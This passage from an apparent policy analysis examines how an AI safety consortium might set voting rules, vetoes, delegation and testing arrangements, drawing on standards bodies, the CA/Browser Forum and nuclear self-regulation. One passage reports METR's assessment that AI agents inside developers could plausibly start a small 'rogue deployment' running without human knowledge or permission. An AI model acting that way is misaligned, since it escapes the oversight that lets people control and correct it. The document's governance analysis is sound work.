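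The outcome also depends on the fallback. Suppose a standard of 4 is already in force and four votes can change it. The firm that prefers 5 is only one step from its preference, so it will accept at most 6, and the secretariat can no longer get 7. A sunset clause, under which a standard expires unless members renew it, would return the fallback to 1 on expiry and let the secretariat get 7 again. Romer and Rosenthal similarly warned that sunset bills in the US Congress could strengthen the agencies that Congress wanted to control.

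Under unanimity, the same expiry clause helps the most reluctant firm. Without the clause, no firm can lower the standard from 4 unless all the others agree, but the clause lets the firm that prefers 2 wait for the standard to expire and then refuse to renew it above 3. A compulsory review that leaves the old standard in force until members agree on a replacement avoids both problems.

The secretariat's advantage depends on knowing what the members will accept. If it needs five votes and proposes a standard of 6 instead of 5, it loses the vote and there is no standard. Firms have good reason to understate what they would accept, but Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows. Their paper presents a theory and proposes a test, but does not measure the effect. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that control of the agenda alone seemed enough to control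 a group's decision in some circumstances, but the range of those circumstances was not known.

### Vetoes can also protect the secretariat

George Tsebelis, a political scientist, uses the term "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), he argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their preferences move further apart and as the required majority rises. His examples include the European Union, whose governments moved from unanimity in practice to supermajority voting under a treaty that took effect in 1987. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The voting rule was not the only cause, because the governments had also decided that they wanted a single market.

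Tsebelis shows that a veto makes no difference if its holder's preferences lie between those of two other veto players, because they would already block anything it would block. If a seventh firm that preferred 4 joined the consortium with a full veto, the secretariat would still get 3. If the new firm preferred 1.5, the result would fall to 2. Founders considering an applicant under unanimity can therefore learn more from how reluctant it is compared with existing members than from the number of vetoes.

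Absences can create vetoes that nobody intended. Tsebelis points out that when a rule requires a majority of all members, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Suppose four of the six firms must approve a test, and a conflict-of-interest rule keeps two from voting because they have launches at stake. The remaining four must then all agree, so each has a veto. The consortium can avoid this by calculating the required majority from only the firms entitled to vote on the matter.

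Tsebelis also finds that courts and officials have more freedom when the politicians who could overrule them have many vetoes. The same applies to a secretariat. Suppose its staff set the level by interpreting a vague standard, and the members can vote to replace it. If four votes are enough, the staff cannot keep the level at 7, because the firms that prefer 2, 3, 5 and 6 will replace it with 6. If five votes are needed, 7 stands. Under unanimity even 8 would stand, because the firm that prefers 8 would veto any change.

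Unanimity therefore limits the secretariat to 3 when it needs the members' approval, but leaves it almost free when they must be unanimous to reverse its decisions. Founders who want to control the staff should avoid copying the voting rule for adopting standards into the clause on overturning staff decisions.

### Delegating and keeping control

Political scientists describe delegation as a relationship between principals, who hand over authority, and an agent, who uses it. Pollack lists four reasons governments delegate to international bodies, and all four apply to a consortium. An agent can check whether members keep their promises. It can fill gaps in an agreement where members could not foresee every case. It can write rules that are too technical for members to debate, or that need an author with no reason to favour any one member. It can also control the agenda, which prevents the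 losers of each vote from endlessly reopening it.

Pollack found that these reasons predicted well which powers European governments gave the Commission and the Court of Justice. They almost completely failed to predict the powers of the European Parliament, which governments strengthened because they worried about democratic legitimacy. Firms might likewise give a secretariat more authority than efficiency requires if they hope that customers and governments will trust the result.

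The agent may pursue its own aims instead of its principals'. Members can limit this in advance by defining its mandate and procedures. Afterwards they can monitor it, overrule it, cut its budget or replace its leaders. But members must decide to use each of these controls, and Pollack notes that an agent can exploit disagreement among its principals to escape punishment. He calls changing the Commission's mandate by treaty the "nuclear option", because it requires every government's consent.

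Members' control over appointments can bring back the veto it was meant to replace. If four votes are enough to choose the director, the firms that prefer 2, 3, 5 and 6 can pick someone who will stop at 6. If the choice must be unanimous, the firm that prefers 2 can reject every candidate likely to go above 3. A yearly budget that needs unanimous approval has a similar effect, because any firm can threaten to block the secretariat's entire budget over one decision it dislikes. Fixed terms and multi-year budgets make such threats less frequent, but they leave members with a bad director for longer.

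Members can review the secretariat's work through regular inspections or by waiting for complaints. Inspections take time and cover only a small part of what an agent does, as Pollack explains. Waiting for complaints takes less work, but in a safety consortium they would come mostly from firms that the staff had treated strictly. A firm whose model passed too easily has no reason to complain, so relying on complaints would push the staff towards leniency. Letting outside researchers file complaints would help offset this.

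### How good is the case for a veto?

A veto protects members against a secretariat that makes mistakes. Suppose each of the six firms accepts a good proposal with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.5, again independently. Unanimity lets through only 2 per cent of bad proposals, compared with 11 per cent when five votes are enough and 34 per cent when four are. It also blocks 47 per cent of good proposals, while the five-vote rule blocks 11 per cent. On these invented numbers, unanimity is worthwhile only if bad proposals are common or very harmful. The calculation also overstates the protection a veto gives, because it assumes that firms judge proposals on their merits, whereas a firm may accept a mistake that hurts only its competitors.

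The protection a veto gives against a captured secretariat is just as uneven. If one large member controls the staff, a small firm can veto a standard written to its disadvantage. But if the staff have become too close to the whole industry, they will probably never propose a stricter test, and a veto doesn't help because it can only block proposals. The public needs protection from this second kind of capture, and independent directors with the right to put tests on the agenda would provide more of it than a veto does.

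The strongest argument for a veto is that some firms won't join without one. Buchanan and Tullock reasoned that people who could be severely harmed by a collective decision may prefer to stay out unless the voting rule is close to unanimity. For an AI developer, such harm could come from a leak of its training methods or its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A firm that joined despite fearing a leak would share less with the secretariat's staff, which would make their tests worse.

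Protecting a firm's secrets justifies only a much narrower veto than the usual one. A firm can have an absolute right to keep its secrets from other members without any right to block a standard that applies to everyone. Access by the secretariat is a harder case, because a firm that can refuse entry to the secretariat's staff can avoid a test altogether. The rules might therefore let a firm object to a particular evaluator but require it to accept another.

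One argument for delegation is that it speeds up decisions. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that a single decision-maker would be the most efficient arrangement if the effort of reaching agreement were the only concern. But they argue that nobody would rationally let one person make important decisions that might harm them. A director's authority to act alone is therefore easiest to defend where delay would do serious harm and members can easily undo a mistake. A warning to other firms can meet both conditions. An order to withdraw a product is harder to undo, because customers may already have switched to a competitor.

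Delegation can also make a promise more credible, because a director with no product to launch has less reason to relax a test when a launch is near. Vetoes can support commitment too. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the predominant view in political science is that countries with more veto players are better able to commit to a policy but less able to adapt it. A veto helps firms keep a strict standard that is already in force, but a new consortium usually starts with no standard, and a veto then lets a member block the first one. The loss of adaptability is more serious for AI, because a test that nobody updates becomes less informative as models improve.

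A consortium could get both advantages by making it easier to tighten a standard than to loosen it. Suppose tightening takes the votes of four of the six firms and loosening takes five. The secretariat proposes 7 and gets its four votes. The firms that prefer 2, 3, 5 and 6 would then like to return to 6, but they are one vote short, so 7 stays. The firms that prefer 2 and 3 can foresee this, however, and may refuse to sign.

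## Who approves a safety standard

A member that expects to lose the vote on a safety standard can still delay the standard before or after the vote. Before the vote, somebody has to propose the standard, draft it and answer comments. Afterwards, somebody has to publish it and the members have to adopt it, and a firm that lost the vote may appeal. Most of this process repeats when models improve.

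| Step | Who can stall it | Who or what can break the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members, if only they can put items on the agenda | Staff or independent directors with their own right to propose |
| Drafting | The drafters, often engineers on loan from member firms | A chair who can replace them, or staff who can submit a rival draft |
| Comment | Anyone, if the editor must resolve every comment | A closing date, and an editor who can reject comments with written reasons |
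| Ballot | A blocking minority, or absentees if they count as votes against | A count that leaves out absentees and objections without reasons |
| Publication | Whoever releases the text, or a member that claims it contains secrets | A publication date that follows automatically from the vote |
| Adoption | Each member, by carrying on as before | Customers, suppliers or governments that insist on the standard |
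| Appeal | The losing firm, if an appeal suspends the standard | A deadline for the ruling, with the standard in force meanwhile |
| Revision | Any firm that prefers the old version | Staff with delegated authority over updates |

The launching firm in the seven-firm case needs a delay of only three weeks, so the comment stage suits it best. It can send forty technical comments on the last permitted day. If the editor has to resolve each one before the draft moves on, the firm gets its delay without voting against the test. If the editor only has to answer each one, the replies take a few days' work.

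Even a large standards body may have little control over its own agenda. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, react to proposals that their members have approved. In a consortium that copied this, the secretariat would have to wait for a firm to request a stricter test.

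Drafting can involve several smaller approvals. The Joint Development Foundation's *Membership Agreement* includes a template charter for standards projects, which a small project on patent data has used. Any participant in a working group can submit a first text, but the group must approve it before it becomes the official draft and again when the work is complete. A steering committee then gives final approval. AOUSD (2026), a consortium that standardises a format for 3D scenes, has another committee that reviews drafts and sends them to the steering committee with a written recommendation. Each extra step may catch mistakes, but it also gives opponents another chance to delay the standard.

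The template is weak on publication and appeals. The project's chair publishes an approved text wherever the working group agrees, which may be somewhere only participants can see. Outsiders might therefore be unable to read a safety standard that members claimed to follow. Appeals against the steering committee's decisions go back to the committee and its chair, who must reply in writing "within a reasonable time".

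A firm can also choose which body's standard to adopt. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards bodies and related groups the company takes part in. A developer with that many memberships can lose an argument in one body and say it follows another's standard instead.

### How four standards bodies deal with objections

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and each has one vote. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members, those that have committed to work on the subject, are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without a technical reason don't count. If only participating members vote, the quarter rule is stricter. The two-thirds rule matters when many other members vote yes, because it prevents them from outvoting the participating members.

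In a consortium, the rule on reasons would be more useful than the double count. To vote no, the launching firm would have to explain what was technically wrong with ten attempts, in a form that the secretariat and the other firms could answer. A determined firm will find something to write, but a weak written reason would embarrass it more than a no vote without one.

ISO's procedure is too slow for tests of frontier models. The main ballot lasts twelve weeks, and a final ballot can add eight more. Fort describes slowness as a particular problem for AI and adds that ISO typically revises a standard every five years, although the responsible committee can start a revision at any time.

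The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, avoids voting in its working groups. People take part as individuals, and each group's chair judges whether it has reached "rough consensus", meaning that the group has considered and answered every serious objection, even if the objector is still unhappy. Even when a hundred people support a standard, one engineer can block it by finding a real flaw, but not by repeating an objection the group has already answered. Anyone who thinks the chair judged wrongly can appeal to more senior bodies within the IETF.

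openIDL's *Governance* sets out a similar rule for a project on insurance data. A maintainer, the person in charge of a specification, weighs the dominant view and the nature of the objections, and must document the evidence of consensus. This kind of rule gives a lot of power to one person. In the seven-firm case it would matter greatly whether the chair came from the secretariat or from a firm with a model to launch. A chair from the secretariat could let the test through over the launching firm's objection, provided that the written reasons were good enough to survive an appeal.

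The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology, used to let its Director, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, decide formal objections. His most disputed ruling concerned Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface that lets browsers play copy-protected video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group and W3C member, wanted members to promise not to sue security researchers for getting around the protection. Berners-Lee approved the standard in July 2017 without such a promise, and the group forced a vote of the members. In September the W3C announced that members had backed the standard by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned.

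That result would have failed both of ISO's tests if they had applied to the whole membership, since about 65 per cent of the votes cast were in favour and 35 per cent against. But the main browsers already supported the interface, so a different voting rule could have denied it the W3C's endorsement and would probably have changed little for people watching films.

In 2023 the W3C moved the Director's role in these disputes to a Council, which consists of the chief executive and the members of two advisory groups. The W3C's members elect most of the people in those groups. Staff first look for a compromise, and must start forming a Council within 90 days if they can't find one. The Council seeks consensus but can decide by majority. A Council is a more realistic model for a safety consortium than a Director, because few people have the standing that Berners-Lee had with the web's developers.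 But Council members often work for W3C member companies, so an AI version would need a strict rule on conflicts of interest.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other organisations to write standards, and its due process rules require them to give public notice, consider objections, hear appeals and keep a balance of interests among the voters. For a safety standard, balance usually means that no single interest category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats in the voting body. All the voters in the seven-firm consortium are producers. If each firm kept its vote, the consortium would need at least fourteen other voters to meet this test. Alternatively, the firms could share three seats in a body of nine.

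The ANSI test addresses the risk that all the firms will agree on a safety test that is too easy. The other procedures can miss this risk, because a body made up only of developers can satisfy ISO's double count or reach rough consensus on a weak standard. Packing a committee can also create antitrust liability. But balance reduces expertise, because few people outside the developers know frontier models well. Fort similarly rates broad international groups high on legitimacy but low on expertise and responsiveness. A reasonable compromise would be to give outsiders most of the votes, have the firms' engineers do much of the drafting, and require written reasons for every objection.

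### How browser makers defeated the certificate issuers' veto

The CA/Browser Forum shows how another party's control of the market can affect a formal veto. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Each major browser maker decides which issuers its products trust. The Forum, founded in 2005, brings issuers and browser makers together to write common rules. A ballot needs the support of two-thirds of voting issuers and a majority of voting browser makers, so either group can block it.

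In 2019 a certificate could last for up to 825 days. Browser makers wanted shorter lifetimes, partly because a thief who copies a site's key may be able to impersonate the site until the certificate expires. Methods for cancelling certificates early were unreliable. A ballot proposed a limit of 398 days, about thirteen months. All seven voters on the browser side supported it. Among the issuers, 11 voted for it, 20 voted against and two abstained. Many of the issuers' customers still replaced certificates by hand, and the change would have doubled their work.

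The veto defeated the ballot, but five months later, in February 2020, Apple announced that its products would reject certificates issued from 1 September that lasted longer than 398 days. Apple did not need the Forum's permission to decide what its own software would accept. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the Forum's members voted it into their common rules before it took effect.

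In April 2025 the Forum voted on an Apple proposal to cut the maximum lifetime much further. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted supported it. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

The issuers changed their minds for more than one reason. By 2025 far more websites renewed certificates automatically, which made short lifetimes less of a burden, and some issuers sold the renewal software. Issuers also knew what had happened after they voted no in 2019, so they had reason to expect that another no vote wouldn't prevent the change and to bargain over its terms instead. They did get a slower schedule in return for their votes. Apple's first draft, from October 2024, would have reached 45 days in 2027, about two years before the final schedule reached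 47.

The issuers' veto therefore still gave them some leverage after 2020, but only as much as the browser makers would concede to avoid acting alone. Issuers could use it to delay shorter certificate lifetimes, but no longer to prevent them.

### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI

Apple's position was unusually strong. A website needs its certificate to work in every major browser, so the strictest browser's limit applies to every site. Compliance is easy to check, because the certificate contains its expiry date and the browser reads it. Apple also risks little by rejecting a certificate, because the owner of a site that stops working on iPhones will replace the certificate long before visitors switch phones.

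Many developers depend on cloud hosts to run models and reach customers, so a host could enforce a standard by refusing to serve any model that had not passed the consortium's test. But a developer needs only one host, so enforcement would be only as strict as the most lenient host, and a developer with its own data centres might not need a host at all. A host also can't tell whether a model is safe by inspecting its files, so it would have to rely on an evaluator's report. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both cloud hosts and members of the Frontier Model Forum, so each would be judging its own models or its competitors'.

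An insurer has a better motive, because it pays when a system causes damage that its policy covers. In the Linux Foundation's (2026) announcement of the Appia Foundation, a new AI standards body, Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla AI, argued that credible shared criteria make AI systems more insurable. His company would benefit if he is right. Insurers would probably have more influence over a bank or a hospital that uses AI than over a big developer, which may be able to go without cover. If enough banks and hospitals asked their suppliers for the same test, that would put indirect pressure on developers. Competition between insurers reduces their influence, since a customer can look for one that asks fewer questions. The worst accidents may also be too large for any policy to cover, which weakens an insurer's interest in preventing them.

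Government buyers are the most promising candidates. A government can require a standard in its contracts, and a developer that wants to sell to a country's defence ministry can't choose a more lenient one there. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The six governments could start with their own purchases by asking every bidder for the same evidence, whether or not it has signed.

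However, the six are not the largest customers, and they do not include the United States or China. A government may also want the most capable model badly enough to waive the test. And the test covers only what the government buys, unless the developer finds it cheaper to meet the standard for all its customers than to maintain a separate version.

A gatekeeper can also be wrong, and issuers who disagreed with Apple in 2020 had nowhere to appeal. A cloud host with the same power could use a safety requirement as a pretext to keep a rival off its servers. A consortium that wants a gatekeeper's help should want it to enforce a standard that someone else wrote in public, with reasons and a right of appeal.

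### What the Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation produce

The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs, technical reports and public comments, and has workstreams on biology, cyber risks, AI security and safety frameworks. Its website has a heading for each type of publication but none for how it approves them. Since an operating board of members' employees oversees the staff, the staff probably draft a report with the firms' specialists and the firms then agree to the text. If so, a member could get an awkward sentence removed without any formal right to, because the Forum would hardly want to publish over the objection of a company that pays for it.

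Such a veto does limited damage while the reports are only advice. It would do more if a regulator or a buyer treated the reports as the industry standard, because the firms would then have written their own obligations without a public comment period. Fort notes that voluntary standards can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. The Forum could prepare for this by stating in each report who approved it and whether any member disagreed.

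The Appia Foundation is closer to a conventional standards body. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, launched it in June 2026 with thirteen initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic or Meta. According to Appia, its specifications will turn existing standards and regulations into criteria that an assessor can check a system against. One layer will cover what a standard or regulation requires of a system, and another will cover how to evaluate whether the system meets those requirements.

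Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems and the employer's own staff configure it. Under Appia's design, each party provides evidence only for the part it controls, and the others can rely on that evidence. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but a lenient specification for language models would affect every product that used one, so it matters who approves that specification.

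The Appia Foundation's members write its specifications in working groups open to all members. Its steering committee will decide whether the foundation should develop its own certification schemes. Appia says its members work under the Joint Development Foundation's standards framework. The Joint Development Foundation's template charter says the steering committee should try to reach consensus and, if it can't, needs the support of three-quarters of those who regularly attend.

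If Appia used that rule and all thirteen initial members sat on the committee, a specification would need ten votes and any four members could block it. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Appia groups together as providers of models, platforms and computing, could therefore block a specification together. An abstention would have the same effect as a vote against, but a company that missed more than half of the last four meetings would no longer be counted, which is a sensible guard against members stalling votes by staying away. Nobody above the committee could break a deadlock, because the Joint Development Foundation leaves projects to operate independently.

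Clubic points out that Appia's founders will write rules that they will have to follow. But the membership is more balanced than a developers' club would be. The four providers hold less than a third of the thirteen memberships, which would be within ANSI's usual limit. The six industrial and financial companies that use AI in their businesses would exceed that limit, and they may prefer specifications that put most of the work on model developers. The other three members are an insurer and two firms that assess AI systems or help companies comply. Appia also plans an advisory board for academia, government and civil society.

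It is not yet clear how much Appia will do about the most dangerous capabilities. Craig Shank, its executive director, introduced it by talking about decisions on loans, schools and jobs, while OpenAI expects it to help turn frontier practices into technical standards. The template charter would make frontier work awkward. It treats everything members disclose in meetings as non-confidential, even though they need approval to publish it, so a developer is unlikely to explain there how someone defeated its safeguards.

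The Appia Foundation describes conformity as a technical result and leaves its legal meaning to whoever imposes the obligation. Passing an Appia assessment therefore will not make a company compliant with the law. Appia can produce criteria for others to use in approval decisions, but it doesn't intend to make those decisions itself.

### Which parts of a standard to delegate

A standard for a dangerous capability needs a threshold, a test method and a way to update both. The threshold sets how much risk to the public is acceptable, and expertise in testing does not give the secretariat's staff a special right to make that judgement. Fort suggests that safety thresholds suit small groups of like-minded countries, because the thresholds reflect the participants' values and appetite for risk. For the same reason, a consortium should put thresholds to a vote, preferably by a board on which independent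 directors outnumber those from the firms.

Test methods suit delegation better, since they raise questions that experiments can answer. But a change of method can in effect move the threshold without a vote. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 20 per cent of its attempts, and a single break-in is enough to fail the test. The model would fail 20 per cent of the time if given one attempt, and 89 per cent of the time if given ten independent attempts. The launching firm would be right to complain that the "technical" change had made the standard much stricter.

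The members can deal with this by defining the threshold without reference to the test. They might bar firms from releasing any model that gives an attacker with a week and a stated budget a better than even chance of breaking into a particular kind of network. The staff would then choose the number of attempts and the tools to use in the test so that they could estimate that chance as accurately as possible. If ten attempts gave a better estimate than one, the staff could switch to ten without changing the members' decision.

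Staff also need limits that others can check. OpenAI has listed what an evaluation of a frontier model should disclose, including the model's tools, the methods for drawing out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the result. A consortium could let its staff set all of these within a maximum cost per model, but require them to run both the old and new methods on the same several models before switching. Everyone could then see how much of a change in the results came from the new method.

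The case for delegating decisions to the secretariat's staff is strongest for updates to tests, because models can change within months and a members' vote on every revision would leave old tests in use. If the staff released a new version on a fixed date each quarter, with two weeks for comments, a firm would know the date when it planned a launch and would find it harder to claim that the change was aimed at its product. The members could keep the right to reverse an update by a vote of, say, five out of seven, with the new version in force until they did.

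The members can also approve a series of changes at once, as the CA/Browser Forum did in 2025 when it set its limits up to 2029 in one ballot. The seven firms could agree today on ten attempts from January and thirty from July. This works when everyone can see in which direction the standard needs to change. Nobody can schedule a test for a dangerous capability that no model has yet shown, so the staff will need authority to write that test when the capability appears.

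## Who tests models and acts on the results

Once a consortium has adopted a standard, someone has to test models against it and respond when one fails. This requires deciding which models to test, who picks the evaluator, what access the evaluator gets, who sees the result, who may publish it and who can delay a release. Bylaws that simply give "evaluation" to the secretariat may settle only one or two of these questions.

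A firm that decides which of its own models need testing can avoid testing a new one by calling it a minor update to a model that has already passed. The rules therefore need a trigger that the firm doesn't judge for itself, such as a score on a named benchmark. The choice of evaluator also matters, because some test more thoroughly than others. Evaluators may get only a few hundred questions to the public version of a model, or they may get unlimited use of a version without safeguards, along with a record of its reasoning.

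The right to see a test result doesn't necessarily include the right to publish it. If the secretariat's staff know that a model has failed but have promised to keep the result confidential, they can't warn the other members or the public. In the seven-firm case, even a published result may have no effect if the launching firm alone sets the release date.

### How a firm can keep a veto after giving up its vote

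Even if the launching firm has agreed that the secretariat may test any model without a vote, the firm can still hinder the secretariat's work in ways that look like ordinary caution and sometimes are. It can spend two of its three remaining weeks negotiating a confidentiality agreement, supply the model with its safeguards on, or limit the number of queries so that the staff can't finish ten attempts. It can also let the test go ahead and then declare the results a trade secret.

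METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the best public account of this kind of power. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and much private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring.

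The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR described this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Each company could also redact private information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

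None of this proves that a company suppressed an important finding, and METR stands by its conclusions. But an evaluator who needs a firm's goodwill for the next round has a reason to be accommodating in this one. A second round has already taken place, from August to October 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

A consortium can weaken this practical veto by counting a test as failed if the staff can't complete it for lack of access. The launching firm then gains nothing by stalling. The rules can also set the minimum access in advance and limit redactions to a list of secrets, with someone other than the firm deciding whether a passage contains one.

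### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has evaluated American nuclear plants for more than forty years without any legal power over their owners. The utilities founded it in December 1979, after the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. A presidential commission on the accident had recommended stricter federal regulation and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

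Senior executives from the industry make up INPO's operating board. After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, an inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers who joined for that inspection only and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and one or two more on the report. INPO inspected each of the 66 sites this way every 24 months.

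This mix lets the central staff keep standards consistent while the visitors supply recent experience of running a plant. Visitors also take home whatever the other plant does better. AI developers would find this arrangement harder to copy. American utilities mostly served separate territories when INPO began, so visitors learned little they could use to compete with their hosts, but an engineer from a rival AI developer might learn something very valuable.

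INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At the time of the commission's study, about 40 per cent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. Only the utilities' chief executives and site managers see the assessments. At a yearly conference, INPO's president meets the chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others immediately.

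Insurance gives the grades a financial effect. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures nuclear plants, would cover the Philadelphia Electric Company only if the company had INPO send the insurer every evaluation of its nuclear units. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed insurance rates among the reasons members take INPO seriously, along with numerical grades, confidentiality and pressure from the industry. The insurer can react to a bad report without INPO having to publish it.

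### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was INPO's hardest case. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, recounted the case in a letter that Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

INPO's evaluators found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low", sent a special letter when management became defensive, and met the two top executives privately in April 1986. That autumn the grade improved to 4. The Deepwater Horizon commission later wrote that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for fifteen months after receiving one. Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer in that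 time.

The NRC ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented the engineers and once kept one out of the controls area. The engineers first told the company's management what they saw, and when that failed, they told the NRC. INPO had warned for years about weak supervision, but its periodic visits had apparently not revealed how bad things were on an ordinary night.

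In December 1987 Philadelphia Electric still refused to show INPO the files of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned the company's chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts". INPO had no such legal right, but after a long conversation the company let one INPO manager read the files at its headquarters. The company probably agreed partly because it needed to satisfy outsiders before it could restart the plant. The files included allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights there.

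Pate had already briefed a committee of the company's board in August. On 11 January 1988 he wrote to its chairman that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and that senior management was responsible although only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He asked for copies to go to every director, the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, writing in a covering note that it raised no new substantive issues. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned five days later, after the criticism had become public.

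INPO's strongest form of pressure was therefore to share its findings more widely. The letter worked because it went to people with powers INPO lacked, namely directors, who could replace the managers, and the NRC, which could keep the reactors shut down. A secretariat that copies INPO should find out in advance what its members' directors and insurers would do with a bad result. If they would do nothing, a confidential grade is little more than advice.

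### What the regulator added and what secrecy cost

The General Electric engineers could take their evidence to the NRC when the company ignored them, and the NRC could stop the reactors and set the terms for restarting them. Its chairman, Lando Zech (1988), promised that Peach Bottom would stay shut until the NRC was satisfied that the public was safe. The NRC (1988) confirmed that the fine was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

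However, the NRC did not act quickly. It had criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report, nine months before the shutdown, and its chairman had met the chief executive privately that November. In 2001, its inspectors were worried enough about corrosion at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, to prepare an emergency shutdown order, but the NRC did not issue it. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, the agency's own inspector general found that senior officials had delayed the order, partly to spare the plant's finances.

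In early 2002, workers found a football-sized hole in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), the NRC later estimated that no American incident since Three Mile Island had come closer to a meltdown. Neither the NRC, a regulator with full legal powers, nor INPO, a private body that also evaluated the plant, had prevented the damage.

A private evaluator can also lead a regulator to do less. In 1982 the NRC reduced one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the agency was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own. But the NRC had decided about twelve times in two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case concerned faulty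 settings on a type of relief valve. The utilities knew about the problem, but INPO's notices, unlike the NRC's, were not public. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whatever INPO had done.

Cowen explains in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that INPO protected the secrecy of its reports by giving them to the NRC voluntarily, on the condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. An anti-nuclear group sued for the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them, so INPO could stop a public agency from publishing its reports.

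The same group later obtained 56 confidential INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group claimed that the NRC had noted fewer than half the shortcomings INPO had identified. The NRC replied that the two kinds of report differed in scope and detail, and that its overall view of Davis-Besse agreed substantially with INPO's. The difference in scope and detail is a fair objection to comparing counts of shortcomings, but the public could not have checked it without the leak.

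The usual argument for secrecy, which is plausible, is that managers admit more when their words will not appear in a newspaper. INPO's peer pressure does not depend on publicity. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the most favourable account of the system. It describes self-regulation as a surprising success that drew on the industry's sense of itself as a community. An accident at one plant would hurt all the utilities, so the title fits their position.

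INPO's effect on the industry's improvement is hard to isolate because it worked alongside the NRC and every American plant belonged to the same system. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), INPO's representative gave the utilities most of the credit. The safest reading for an AI consortium is that private grades can influence firms that already fear each other's accidents, but someone else must be able to act when a firm ignores its grade. Grades could also help AI developers compare themselves while revealing less to rivals than full reports would.

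### What happened when firms stopped choosing their auditors

In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, plants with high pollution potential must send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative, as described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). They randomly put 233 of 473 plants into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

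Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' visits, and the auditors did not know which ones. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

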